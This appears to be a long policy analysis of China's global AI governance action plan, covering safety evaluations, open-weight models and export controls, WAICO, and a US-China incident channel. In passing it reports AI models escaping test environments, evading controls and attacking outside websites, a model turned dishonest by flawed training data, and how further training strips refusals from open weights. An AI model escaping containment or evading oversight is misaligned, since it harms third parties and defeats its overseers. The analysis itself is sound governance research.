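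According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the Shanghai tests had moved closer to American and British evaluations in the risks they covered and the methods they used. The article still described Chinese work of this kind as far less developed.

For version 1.5, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 newer models. As before, eight were Chinese, but they came from six companies instead of two, which gave the laboratory a much better view of the domestic industry, although DeepSeek was surprisingly missing. In hacking exercises, the models solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning. In another experiment, a model became dishonest in unrelated areas when flawed examples made up only 1–5% of its training data.

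The team also tested remedies. One training method reduced how far models shifted their opinions under persuasion by up to 62%. Reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against unsafe behavior they had picked up from their own memory and tools. The team updated five risk areas but not biological and chemical risks, about which the first report had offered the least reassurance.

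Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that risk indices on its separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May, Concordia AI had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The platform's threshold may not match any of the Shanghai lines, but the rise in its risk indices makes it unwise to quote the mild results of July 2025 as a description of current models.

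The framework itself has moved on as well. Tse and colleagues, whose own document is a companion for open models, described a version 2.0 by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, with specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation and loss of control. Its measures for yellow-zone models include checking users' identities, restricting what goes into and comes out of a model, and supervising where people deploy it. (Despite the similar name, this is a different document from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0.)

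### What mutual recognition would take

Point 12 asks "leading countries in AI" to build the mutual recognition platforms. A country with no laboratory that can assess an advanced model would save a great deal of money and time by accepting foreign test reports, but it would also be relying on the judgement of the country that did the testing. Recognition could then become rather one-sided, with China issuing most of the reports and its partners accepting them.

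Both sides would first need the same tests and the same pass mark. They have some common ground on software. Shanghai AI Lab ran part of its assessment on Inspect, an open-source tool from the British AI Security Institute, and AI45Lab, the site that publishes the Shanghai reports, offers a testing toolkit with more than 25 datasets. Agreeing on what to test for is a bigger obstacle. CAICT acknowledged in a November 2025 report that Chinese and foreign tests use similar approaches, but that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values.

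The laboratories would also need access to the models. China is better placed than most countries because its companies publish so many of their models for download. All eight Chinese models in the first Shanghai test were open, as were six of the eight in the second. A foreign laboratory can examine an open model without permission, but with a closed one it sees only what the company's interface returns, unless the company agrees to more. Even open models change over time. Tse and colleagues advised developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, methods, tools or form of release, so a certificate would have to name the exact version and would soon expire.

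Trust in the laboratories is the hardest requirement to meet. CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models, so a foreign regulator cannot match a result to a product. Politics is another obstacle. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers pointed out that non-commercial contact remains legal but expected the listing to discourage it. A government is unlikely to accept safety certificates from an institute that its own companies may not do business with.

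The evidence from 2026 consists of proposals. In March TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, with vice-chairs from CAICT, CNCERT and a research institute of the police ministry. According to Concordia AI, Zhou used the group's first meeting to call for "exploring" ways to have test results recognised internationally. The plan had gone further eight months earlier, when it asked leading countries to build the platforms. In November the experts of the World Internet Conference listed coordinating safety evaluations, so that their results would be comparable, as the first remaining task. A platform of the kind in point 12 was therefore probably not operating by then, though two institutes could have run a small joint test without announcing it.

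## How does the plan treat open-source AI?

The plan promotes open-source AI with almost no reservations. Point 5 calls for shared platforms and resources, and for lower barriers to using them. The only exception is for sensitive technology, which the plan doesn't define. Beijing has stayed committed to openness since then, but in October 2026 it began requiring companies to register some exports of AI technology, and it has proposed licences for the strongest models.

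In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and share the code. AI companies use the term more loosely for models whose weights they publish. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. "Open-weight" is more exact, because companies usually keep the rest private. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) noted that Chinese developers who publish weights still withhold their training data and training code.

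### What point 5 asks for

Point 5 of the plan, in the official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opens with a sentence on international dialogue and then turns to open source. It calls for cross-border open-source communities, in which developers from different countries work on the same software or models, and for "secure, reliable" platforms to host their work. It also calls for "basic resources" to be shared openly. The stated reasons are all economic or social: cheaper innovation, less duplicate investment, and AI services that more people can use.

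The plan never mentions model weights. "Basic resources" could include them, but the only resources point 5 names are technical documentation and API documentation, which programmers need to connect their software to someone else's. A company could publish both, keep its best model private and still act in line with the plan. The drafters probably did have open-weight models in mind, though, since DeepSeek's had drawn worldwide attention six months earlier.

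Point 5 comes closest to a safety measure when it calls for an "open-source compliance system" and for parties to "clarify and implement the technical safety guidelines for open-source communities". In the software industry, open-source compliance usually means obeying licence terms and tracking whose code is in a product. Such a system would protect copyright but would not affect whether a model can help someone write malware.

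The guidelines are for the communities that host, share and adapt models, so they are less promising than they sound. The most important decision comes earlier, when a developer chooses whether to publish the weights, and Point 5 doesn't call for the developer to test the model first.

The last sentence of point 5 calls for the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". "Non-sensitive" is the only word in the point that exempts any technology from sharing, and the plan doesn't define it or say who decides what is sensitive. One government might call a model sensitive because it gives good advice on growing pathogens, and another might call a chip design sensitive because its competitors lack it. Both would be following the text, but only the first would be limiting a danger. The exemption may not cover the "basic resources" mentioned earlier in the point, since the text doesn't limit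 those to non-sensitive ones.

### Why published weights matter for restraint

A company that runs a model on its own servers can still block a user, add a filter, or switch the model off after release. Anthropic switched off its most advanced models in June 2026, after Washington barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*, the company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it temporarily disabled access worldwide.

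A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these controls. It can delete the download page but not the copies on other people's machines, and it usually doesn't know who has them.

The safeguards inside the model are also vulnerable. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights late in training, and anyone with the weights can continue that training with examples in which the model complies. This takes far less computing power than building the model did, and it can take little data, as Shanghai AI Lab's experiment with flawed training examples suggests. Filters outside the model don't help either, because a user who runs it privately can leave them out.

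A pause would therefore work differently for open and closed models. Suppose tests showed that a published model could help build a weapon, and the government ordered its developer to stop. The developer could halt work on a successor, but existing copies would keep working and their owners could keep improving them. A rule that suspends dangerous models, such as the red-zone measures in Shanghai AI Lab's framework, can be fully effective only if models are tested before publication.

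The size of the largest models gives some protection, because casual users can't run them themselves. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills two terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a criminal group or a state agency could rent servers to run it.

### The case for openness

Premier Li Qiang said at the 2025 conference that China wanted AI to be openly shared and all countries and companies to have equal rights to use it, according to w.media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing* (2025). A country that can't afford to train a large model benefits from a free one that it can adapt to its own language.

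Yao et al. gave the example of Malaysia, where a company called Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. A national laboratory there has adapted models from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to keep data under national control.

Yao et al. also argued that open models turn AI from a resource that a few countries and companies control into a tool for wider development. The Malaysian example supports this only in part, because the country has replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and still depends on foreign chips. But relying on published weights leaves a country less exposed than relying on a service. Users of Anthropic's models lost access in June 2026 because of a decision in Washington, whereas nobody in Beijing could cut off a Malaysian laboratory that already has a copy of the weights. The dispute is hard to settle by compromise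 because the same property that makes an open model impossible to recall also protects its users from losing access.

The other main argument for open models is outside scrutiny, although point 5 doesn't make it. Published weights let outside researchers test a model freely and let security teams run it on confidential material. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reported that Nvidia had founded an alliance on this basis in July 2026, with Microsoft, IBM and others. He added that Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because their spread increases its chip sales.

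A case from the same month supports the argument. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of conference reports, describes a cyber incident involving OpenAI and disclosed by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The defenders turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 after an American proprietary model refused their requests for help. But the case also supports the opposing argument, since a model that answers such requests from defenders will often answer them from attackers.

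China also has its own reasons for supporting open-source AI. ChinaTalk credited openness with winning Chinese companies trust, worldwide users and brand recognition, at some cost in revenue. Kristy Loke, a contributor to the WAIC collection, traced Beijing's interest partly to American technology restrictions since 2018. These motives help explain why point 5 contains so little about risk, though they don't weaken the argument about access.

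### What the models of 2026 can do

The safety objection became harder to dismiss as open models narrowed the gap with the best closed ones by mid-2026. Mint described GLM-5.2 as approaching the leading American systems at a fraction of the price, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported significant progress by Chinese start-ups over the summer, naming Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's latest models. Chinese developers made this progress with limited computing power. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2×10²⁵ operations.

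There is now evidence of actual harm. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reports that, according to the American security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. It also reports that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment belonging to the British government's AI Security Institute, though it did not go on to attack other companies' websites.

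The first finding shows that the model is useful to criminals, but not that the attacks would have failed without it. The second describes how a model behaved in testing, and a closed model could behave the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents that summer in which their models evaded controls and attacked outside websites. The difference is that an American company can withdraw a closed model after such a discovery.

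Evidence on safeguards is thinner and mostly unfavourable. CAICT's poor results for open-source coding models date from 2025 and concern an earlier generation. The 2026 evidence comes from Alvin Wang Graylin's conversations at WAIC. He concluded that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and pay rather little attention to biological or chemical misuse. Several of his contacts said American chip controls left them too little computing power for tests. That is plausible, but companies that want the controls lifted also have an interest in saying so.

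Paul Triolo, in the same collection, was more hopeful about China's growing network of evaluators, but he found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab, the most technically capable of them, could demand access to another company's model before its release. An evaluation done after a model's weights are openly released comes too late to prevent anything.

Some developers have started to take precautions on their own. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a point where harm was possible.

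Reducing a model's ability is a more suitable safeguard for open weights than teaching the model to refuse. If the developer has removed the ability, a user has to teach it again, which takes expertise and data, though a little further training may bring it back if it was only suppressed.

### From open-source initiative to export licences

China launched a separate document on open-source AI, the International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative, at the same opening ceremony as the plan. The initiative promotes joint development, shared governance of open-source ecosystems and respect for intellectual property, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). That summary mentions "responsible AI" only as something to put into use faster. The emphasis on intellectual property fits the narrower reading of the plan's compliance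 system.

The 2026 cooperation plan, which the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued on 17 July 2026, has a chapter on open source. According to 陳 (2026), the chapter encourages international open-source communities, promotes the sharing of general-purpose large models and basic algorithms, and supports countries that adapt open models to local needs. This goes further than point 5 because it includes sharing the models themselves. A separate chapter on safety covers matters such as sharing information about cyber threats and preventing misuse. Neither 陳's summary nor the Global Times (2026) account mentions a compliance system or safety guidelines for open-source communities.

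Another part of the government, the Ministry of Commerce, was already considering limits. Ten days before the cooperation plan came out, Reuters reported that its officials had spent a month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. According to Mint's account of the report, the talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) gave the aims as national security and control of cutting-edge technology.

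At WAIC, however, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. He suggested that the lab heads might not know of the policy, that officials might disagree about it, or that the restriction might be narrower than a general move to closed weights.

The draft rules fit the last explanation best. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of restricted exports, six as prohibitions and 17 as exports that need a licence. The licensing rules cover the core technology of large models, including the weights. A model falls under them if it meets any one of three tests, as ChinaTalk explained:

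- training that took at least 10²⁶ operations
- a size of at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, volume of use or safety

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the second, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Developers could deliberately stay below two trillion parameters, though Alibaba has announced plans for models of five to ten trillion. The third test is the vaguest because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree.

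How much this restricts openness depends on how a model leaves China. The table covers models that would otherwise need a licence and follows the ministry's published answers, which IT之家 reprinted in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| Use through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
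| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local deployment abroad | Licence |

The result is odd if the aim is to contain dangerous abilities. A developer may face a review before installing a powerful model on one foreign customer's servers, but it gets a licence more or less automatically on filing if it publishes the same model for everyone. The foreign customer could then download it. ChinaTalk pointed out that weights released before the rules become final are not covered, which gives companies a reason to publish early.

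The ministry presents the two halves as compatible. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, its spokesperson said the controls would prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control, while automatic licensing would support open-source innovation. The firmest part of the draft would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates and disguises malicious code, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. But the rules cover only exports, so a company could still develop the same technology in China.

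Point 5 of the plan called for the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology but left open what counts as sensitive. The draft, which two Chinese ministries had drawn up fifteen months later, partly answers that question by listing what they consider sensitive. The list includes dangers such as malicious code and commercial assets such as chip designs and computing clusters. ChinaTalk read the controls on frontier models mainly as protection of intellectual property.

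Since 16 October, exporters have had to register the listed technologies before sending them abroad. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned in November that the easier treatment of open-source releases was still only a proposal. IT之家 relayed a report from a state broadcaster's social media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then proceeded with open-source releases and overseas licensing. Registration is the closest thing to a state compliance system for open models, but its purpose is to track exports. The details ChinaTalk listed from the form cover the recipient, the end use and the level of secrecy, but not safety tests.

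The closest match to the safety guidelines is the risk management framework for open-weight models that Tse and colleagues published in 2026. Its advice to developers on testing before and after release is more useful than anything in point 5, but the framework is voluntary and isn't presented as carrying out the plan.

The final rules could still change this. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis of 20 November, described the scope of the controls as unsettled and the details of the easier procedures as incomplete. According to Shivam, Alex Colville, by then at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, also doubted that the promise of immediate clearance had a clear practical meaning. If officials can refuse or delay an "automatic" licence, the ministry will be able to stop an open release before it happens, a power that China's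 export rules have not given it for models of this kind.

Alibaba's decision to release its newest flagship Qwen model without weights is the clearest sign of restraint by a company. Ding and Anderson, who reported the decision in November, linked it to the proposed controls. But the draft controls would give open-source releases an automatic licence, and laboratory heads had already told Graylin that Alibaba's more closed approach was a business decision. A company that hopes to sell access to its best model has a good reason to withhold the weights, whether or not it is concerned about safety.

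Delays are even weaker evidence. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release, and Moonshot's next flagship may also be late. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) attributed the risk of delay largely to an American rule, in force since 19 November, that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced computing power in overseas data centres.

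## What international coordination does the plan propose, and what has been built?

The plan proposes that countries coordinate on AI mainly through the United Nations, supplemented by standards bodies, help for developing countries and contacts between companies. By November 2026 the UN had a scientific panel and a forum on AI, and China had founded an international organisation that the plan does not mention. Most of the progress has been in helping countries obtain and use AI. Coordination on technical standards and on preventing or containing severe harm is well behind. The main step on severe harm is a bilateral channel between Beijing and Washington for reporting incidents, which the plan does not provide for.

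### The plan's design

Five points of the plan deal with coordination between countries. The table, based on the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sorts them by forum and kind of coordination.

| Point | Who coordinates | On what | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | International and national standards bodies | Technical standards on security, industry and ethics | Standards |
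| 10 | Unspecified "open platforms" | Risk information, emergency response, best practices | Danger |
| 11 | United Nations | Digital divide, AI governance in general | Mainly access |
| 12 | "Leading countries in AI" and developing countries | Infrastructure, laboratories, training, data | Mainly access |
| 13 | Companies, think tanks and forums | Uses of AI, ethics, safety | Mixed |

Point 10 focuses the most on danger, and it is the only one of the five points that names no institution or group to carry it out.

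Point 11 calls for taking the UN "as the main channel", with the goal of helping developing countries bridge the digital divide, so access comes first here too. The choice of forum suits China because developing countries hold most of the seats in the General Assembly, while the G7, which also issues statements on AI, does not include China. According to Yao et al., the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, have adopted a declaration that puts the UN at the centre of AI governance and rejects fragmented or duplicate structures. The word "main" still allows for other channels, and China has since used them.

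Point 8 covers standards. It names the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and two federations of national standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The English text supports their "role", while the Chinese text printed by Huanqiu makes them more central by using 依托, "relying on". The three bodies' standards are voluntary until a law or contract requires them. Point 8 also stresses industry's role in speeding up the work, which would give companies some influence over rules they may later have to follow.

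Point 12 of the plan places capacity building for developing countries "high on the agenda of global AI governance" and calls for "concrete actions" from the leading AI countries. These are mutual recognition of tests, shared infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, data sets, and events that match suppliers with buyers.

Point 13 is the loosest of the five. It encourages AI companies from different countries to talk to each other and to cooperate on ethics and safety "in specific domains and scenarios". It also encourages think tanks and forums to keep researchers, developers and regulators in contact. WAIC, held each year in Shanghai, is one such forum, and a company could satisfy the whole point by attending it annually.

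### Sovereignty and enforcement

The plan mentions national sovereignty twice, among the principles in the preamble and in point 11, which calls for a global system based on international law and respect for "national sovereignty and developmental differences". If applied strictly, this principle would prevent any outside body from entering a laboratory or examining an unreleased model without the consent of the government concerned. Each government would also decide which systems count as high-risk. If one government ignored a common rule, the others could complain, but the plan provides no penalty.

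The words "inspect", "verify" and "monitor" do not appear in the English text. "Enforce" appears once, in point 9 on data and privacy protection, where the Chinese text instead uses 遵守 ("comply with").

States can consent to inspection in advance, so respect for sovereignty does not rule it out. China and the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, have agreed to admit international inspectors. At WAIC 2026, several of the people Alvin Wang Graylin spoke to raised the idea of an international standard for AI safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), possibly linked to the UN. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, he called this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation he had encountered. But the IAEA also inspects nuclear sites, and support for a standard does not necessarily mean support for inspections.

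Consent to inspections could be complicated to arrange even if China were willing. Graylin reported that Chinese laboratories still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. Inspectors checking such a training run would need permission from both Beijing and the country hosting the data centre.

The phrase "developmental differences" could also weaken common rules. In climate agreements, similar language has allowed developing countries, including China, to accept lighter duties than rich ones. China would find it hard to claim the same treatment in AI because it is one of the "leading countries" expected to help under point 12. But other governments could use the phrase to delay expensive safety work until their industries had caught up.

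### The UN panel and dialogue

Point 11 supports two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, that were already being set up when the plan came out. According to General Assembly resolution 79/325, the Assembly decided to create the panel in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on UN reform. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025) reports that UN members were still negotiating the terms of reference in New York in July 2025. The Assembly adopted them in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, a month after the plan came out.

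China's support therefore came at a useful time, and its government would find it awkward to delay the two bodies after publicly calling for their "early operation". But the sequence of events does not show that the plan changed the outcome.

The panel of 40 experts from a wide range of countries and disciplines is meant to provide independent scientific assessments. In the dialogue, governments and others exchange views on policy. It formally launched in September 2025 and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Graylin described this as the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance. Participants discussed the panel's preliminary findings, and Yao et al. expected more detailed assessments to follow.

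The Chinese version of the plan calls the panel 国际人工智能科学小组, "international AI scientific panel", leaving out "independent", while the English version gives the full title. Independence is important for a body like this because experts who answered to their governments might hesitate to report that a leading company at home had built something dangerous. The omission could reflect unease about the panel's independence, or it could just be a convenient abbreviation. It had no practical effect, because the resolution that set up the panel has "independent" in its title.

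Either body could discuss limits on AI development. The panel could, for example, report that models had become skilled enough in biology that existing safeguards no longer worked. Such a finding could trigger a pause if governments had already agreed on a condition for one. But the panel's role is to assess evidence, which gives it no power to stop anyone. The dialogue could debate a capability cap directly, since its purpose under point 11 is to promote "safe, fair and inclusive" development and no topic is excluded.

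The bigger obstacle is that few governments seem to want this debate. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions before the Geneva meeting. Graylin reported that most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized capacity building. Only governments can agree to bind each other, so the groups most concerned with safety cannot make such agreements themselves.

Yao et al. describe the same drift outside the UN. They say economic development has become the central theme of national AI policies, and the international AI summits in Paris and India moved away from safety towards innovation and investment. They still recommend "drawing clear red lines on security issues" while countries set aside their differences over development. Yao et al. otherwise praise the plan, but this recommendation goes further than anything in point 11.

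### WAICO

Neither language version of the plan mentions WAICO, although Li Qiang proposed the organisation on the day the plan came out. A new body outside the UN would have fit poorly with the "main channel" clause, though the drafters could have included it under the "inclusive governance platforms" of point 13. It may also have been too early to include WAICO, since no country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony almost a year later, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

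Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote cooperation and global governance, and ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

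Other members described the tasks in more detail. A Kazakh government summary, which Mail.ru's news service reproduced, listed narrowing the technology gap between countries and working out common approaches to governance, standards and safe development. It added that WAICO would deal with AI "exclusively for civilian purposes", which keeps military AI off the agenda, just as the plan does. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by a regional body for communications that several former Soviet states belong to, gave three main functions:

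- harmonising technical standards
- making AI systems from different countries work together
- supporting open-source AI

None of these accounts mentions inspections, penalties or compulsory accident reporting. They are short and also leave out WAICO's organs and voting rules, so they might easily omit a minor safety procedure. They would be less likely to omit a power to inspect AI laboratories, because it would be the most unusual feature of the agreement and governments would have to explain it to every parliament whose approval was needed.

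WAICO's membership limits what it could do about the dangers of AI, whatever its powers. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on the car and technology website Supercar Blondie, gives a full list of signatories that agrees with Reuters' count of ten African and twelve Asian countries. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union.

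Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. By November China counted 38 founding members. China is the only known signatory whose companies build models close to the frontier. Beijing therefore has little reason to propose a limit within WAICO, since it would bind Chinese developers but not their American competitors.

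The organisation did not begin operating when the agreement was signed. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a decision that Beijing Daily published. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first to ratify and referred to WAICO's "preparatory process", Yicai reported. He said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation with the Global South and on capacity building. Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had issued a decree accepting the agreement. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date of both the decree and the agreement's entry into force, so it may have confused the two.

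Observers disagree about how WAICO relates to the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to KBC (2026), Kenya's public broadcaster. He, too, traced it to the Initiative and not to the plan. Graylin described a more critical view, that China is building a parallel institution to set standards and make other countries dependent before the UN produces anything binding. He concluded that this view accurately described China's intentions, but that in substance WAICO's programme matched the UN's plans for developing countries.

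The second half of that judgement is better supported. Guo described WAICO's work in terms that a UN development agency might use. The evidence on intentions is mixed. The BRICS declaration had objected to duplicate governance structures, and China then created a structure that partly overlaps with the UN dialogue. But the absence of Western democracies does not show that China wanted to exclude them, since they may have chosen to stay away, and Guo invited more countries to join.

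### Access and standards

Access is the only area of coordination where governments have made promises specific enough to check. In his speech at WAIC 2026, Xi pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years (Li, 2026, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*). China will also develop AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Thirty countries are to get access to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

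These amounts are modest. The training places average fewer than ten a year per country across more than a hundred developing countries. The pledges in Li's report also include no computing power, which many developing countries lack most. China may have little to spare, because its own laboratories are short of advanced chips.

The UN has also been working on capacity building. Around the Geneva meeting, Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing, and said more than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN capacity-building network. The fund still needed the General Assembly's attention in July. The Chinese and UN efforts cover most of what point 12 asks for, but only part of this is due to the plan. China had issued a separate capacity-building plan in 2024, and training foreign officials is an established part of its diplomacy.

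Work on standards has moved more slowly. Point 8 relies on existing organisations, and harmonising standards is now also one of WAICO's functions. WAICO could help poorer members adopt ISO and ITU standards that they had little part in writing. It could also spread Chinese standards among its members and present the result internationally as a consensus, a risk that Graylin included in the sceptical case against engaging with China on AI. Either way, a common standard for data formats or computing equipment would help trade but do little about severe risks.

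For those risks, a promising idea came from a WAIC 2026 session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most human work. According to Graylin, speakers argued that countries can keep their own rules as long as they agree on how the rules connect. They would share a vocabulary for incidents, a format for reporting them and thresholds for deciding which are serious. The model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies settled how their ships should signal and manoeuvre when they met, though the two sides remained enemies and neither gave up any ships.

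This approach fits the plan's emphasis on sovereignty well because it requires no inspectors or shared law. It would still require considerable technical agreement. For example, one government might count a model leaving its test environment as a serious incident, while another might count only the damage it did afterwards. Agreeing on such definitions would serve point 10 at least as much as point 8, and China and the United States now need them for their own bilateral channel.

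### The channel between Beijing and Washington

The United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Four attendees said the Chinese delegation treated the risk of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

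In November 2024, however, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement restricts how states use AI but does not limit its development. The plan, released eight months later, does not mention the agreement.

Talks revived in the spring of 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. In May, Aalok Mehta, an American expert, said that almost nobody making policy in Washington supported formal talks with China on AI governance. Four months later, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both announcements, which are nearly identical except for one term. The Chinese government wrote "AI", while the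 White House wrote "Super Intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean that the talks are only about machines more intelligent than people.

The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announced channel had no starting date, and that it had not been settled which incidents would justify using it or what information would be shared.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to handle the messages. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution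 expected the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. That threshold is higher than Triolo's, and a notice sent only after such harm would come too late to help a government stop the agent before it reached the hospital.

Some incidents would also embarrass whoever reported them. A warning that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control would reveal what the model could do and perhaps how the developer tested it. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Trust is also low. Graylin's contacts at WAIC were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honor an agreement.

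Graylin judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain much support from Chinese regulators, and that joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. An incident channel might avoid this difficulty, because if an AI agent attacks a country's power grid, the government needs to know where the agent came from, whether or not anyone ordered the attack.

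The most recent account of the channel is *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which the Russian state agency Sputnik published on 11 November. It reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct line to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

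The talks on testing could turn out to be more valuable than the line, because testing a model before release might prevent a problem that the line could only warn about afterwards. They would also involve the two countries whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models, unlike WAICO or a forum of Chinese partners. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested in the VOA article that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Bessent did not mention any agreement on what either government would do if a model failed a test.

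## Which limits on AI development does the plan leave out?

The plan contains no clause that would limit, delay or stop the development or release of an AI system. It sets no capability caps, compute limits, pause conditions or red lines, and it doesn't require developers to get a licence before training a model. A government could use some of the clauses in point 10 as a basis for limits, but the first four points all promote more AI or faster development of it.

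### What a working restraint provision contains

A restraint provision needs six parts to work:

- **Trigger:** the finding or event that brings the limit into force
- **Measurement:** an agreed test of whether the trigger has occurred
- **Decider:** the person or body that rules on the result
- **Required action:** what the developer must then do or stop doing
- **Verification:** a way for outsiders to check that it has done so
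- **Terms for resuming:** what has to be true before work can go on

Shanghai AI Lab's framework has about half of these: a red zone that triggers action, tests for whether a model is in it, and a requirement to suspend work if it is. But the developer decides whether its own model is in the red zone, with no outside check, and also decides when the risk is under control and work can resume.

Scientists from China and the West have been working on the other parts since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, describes their first statement, which came from a meeting near Oxford. That statement proposed red lines and the immediate termination of any system that crossed them. IDAIS's 2024 Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI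 Safety as a Global Public Good*, gave the decision to national authorities. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross a red line, so the regulator would not have to prove that it will. Countries could enforce this by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

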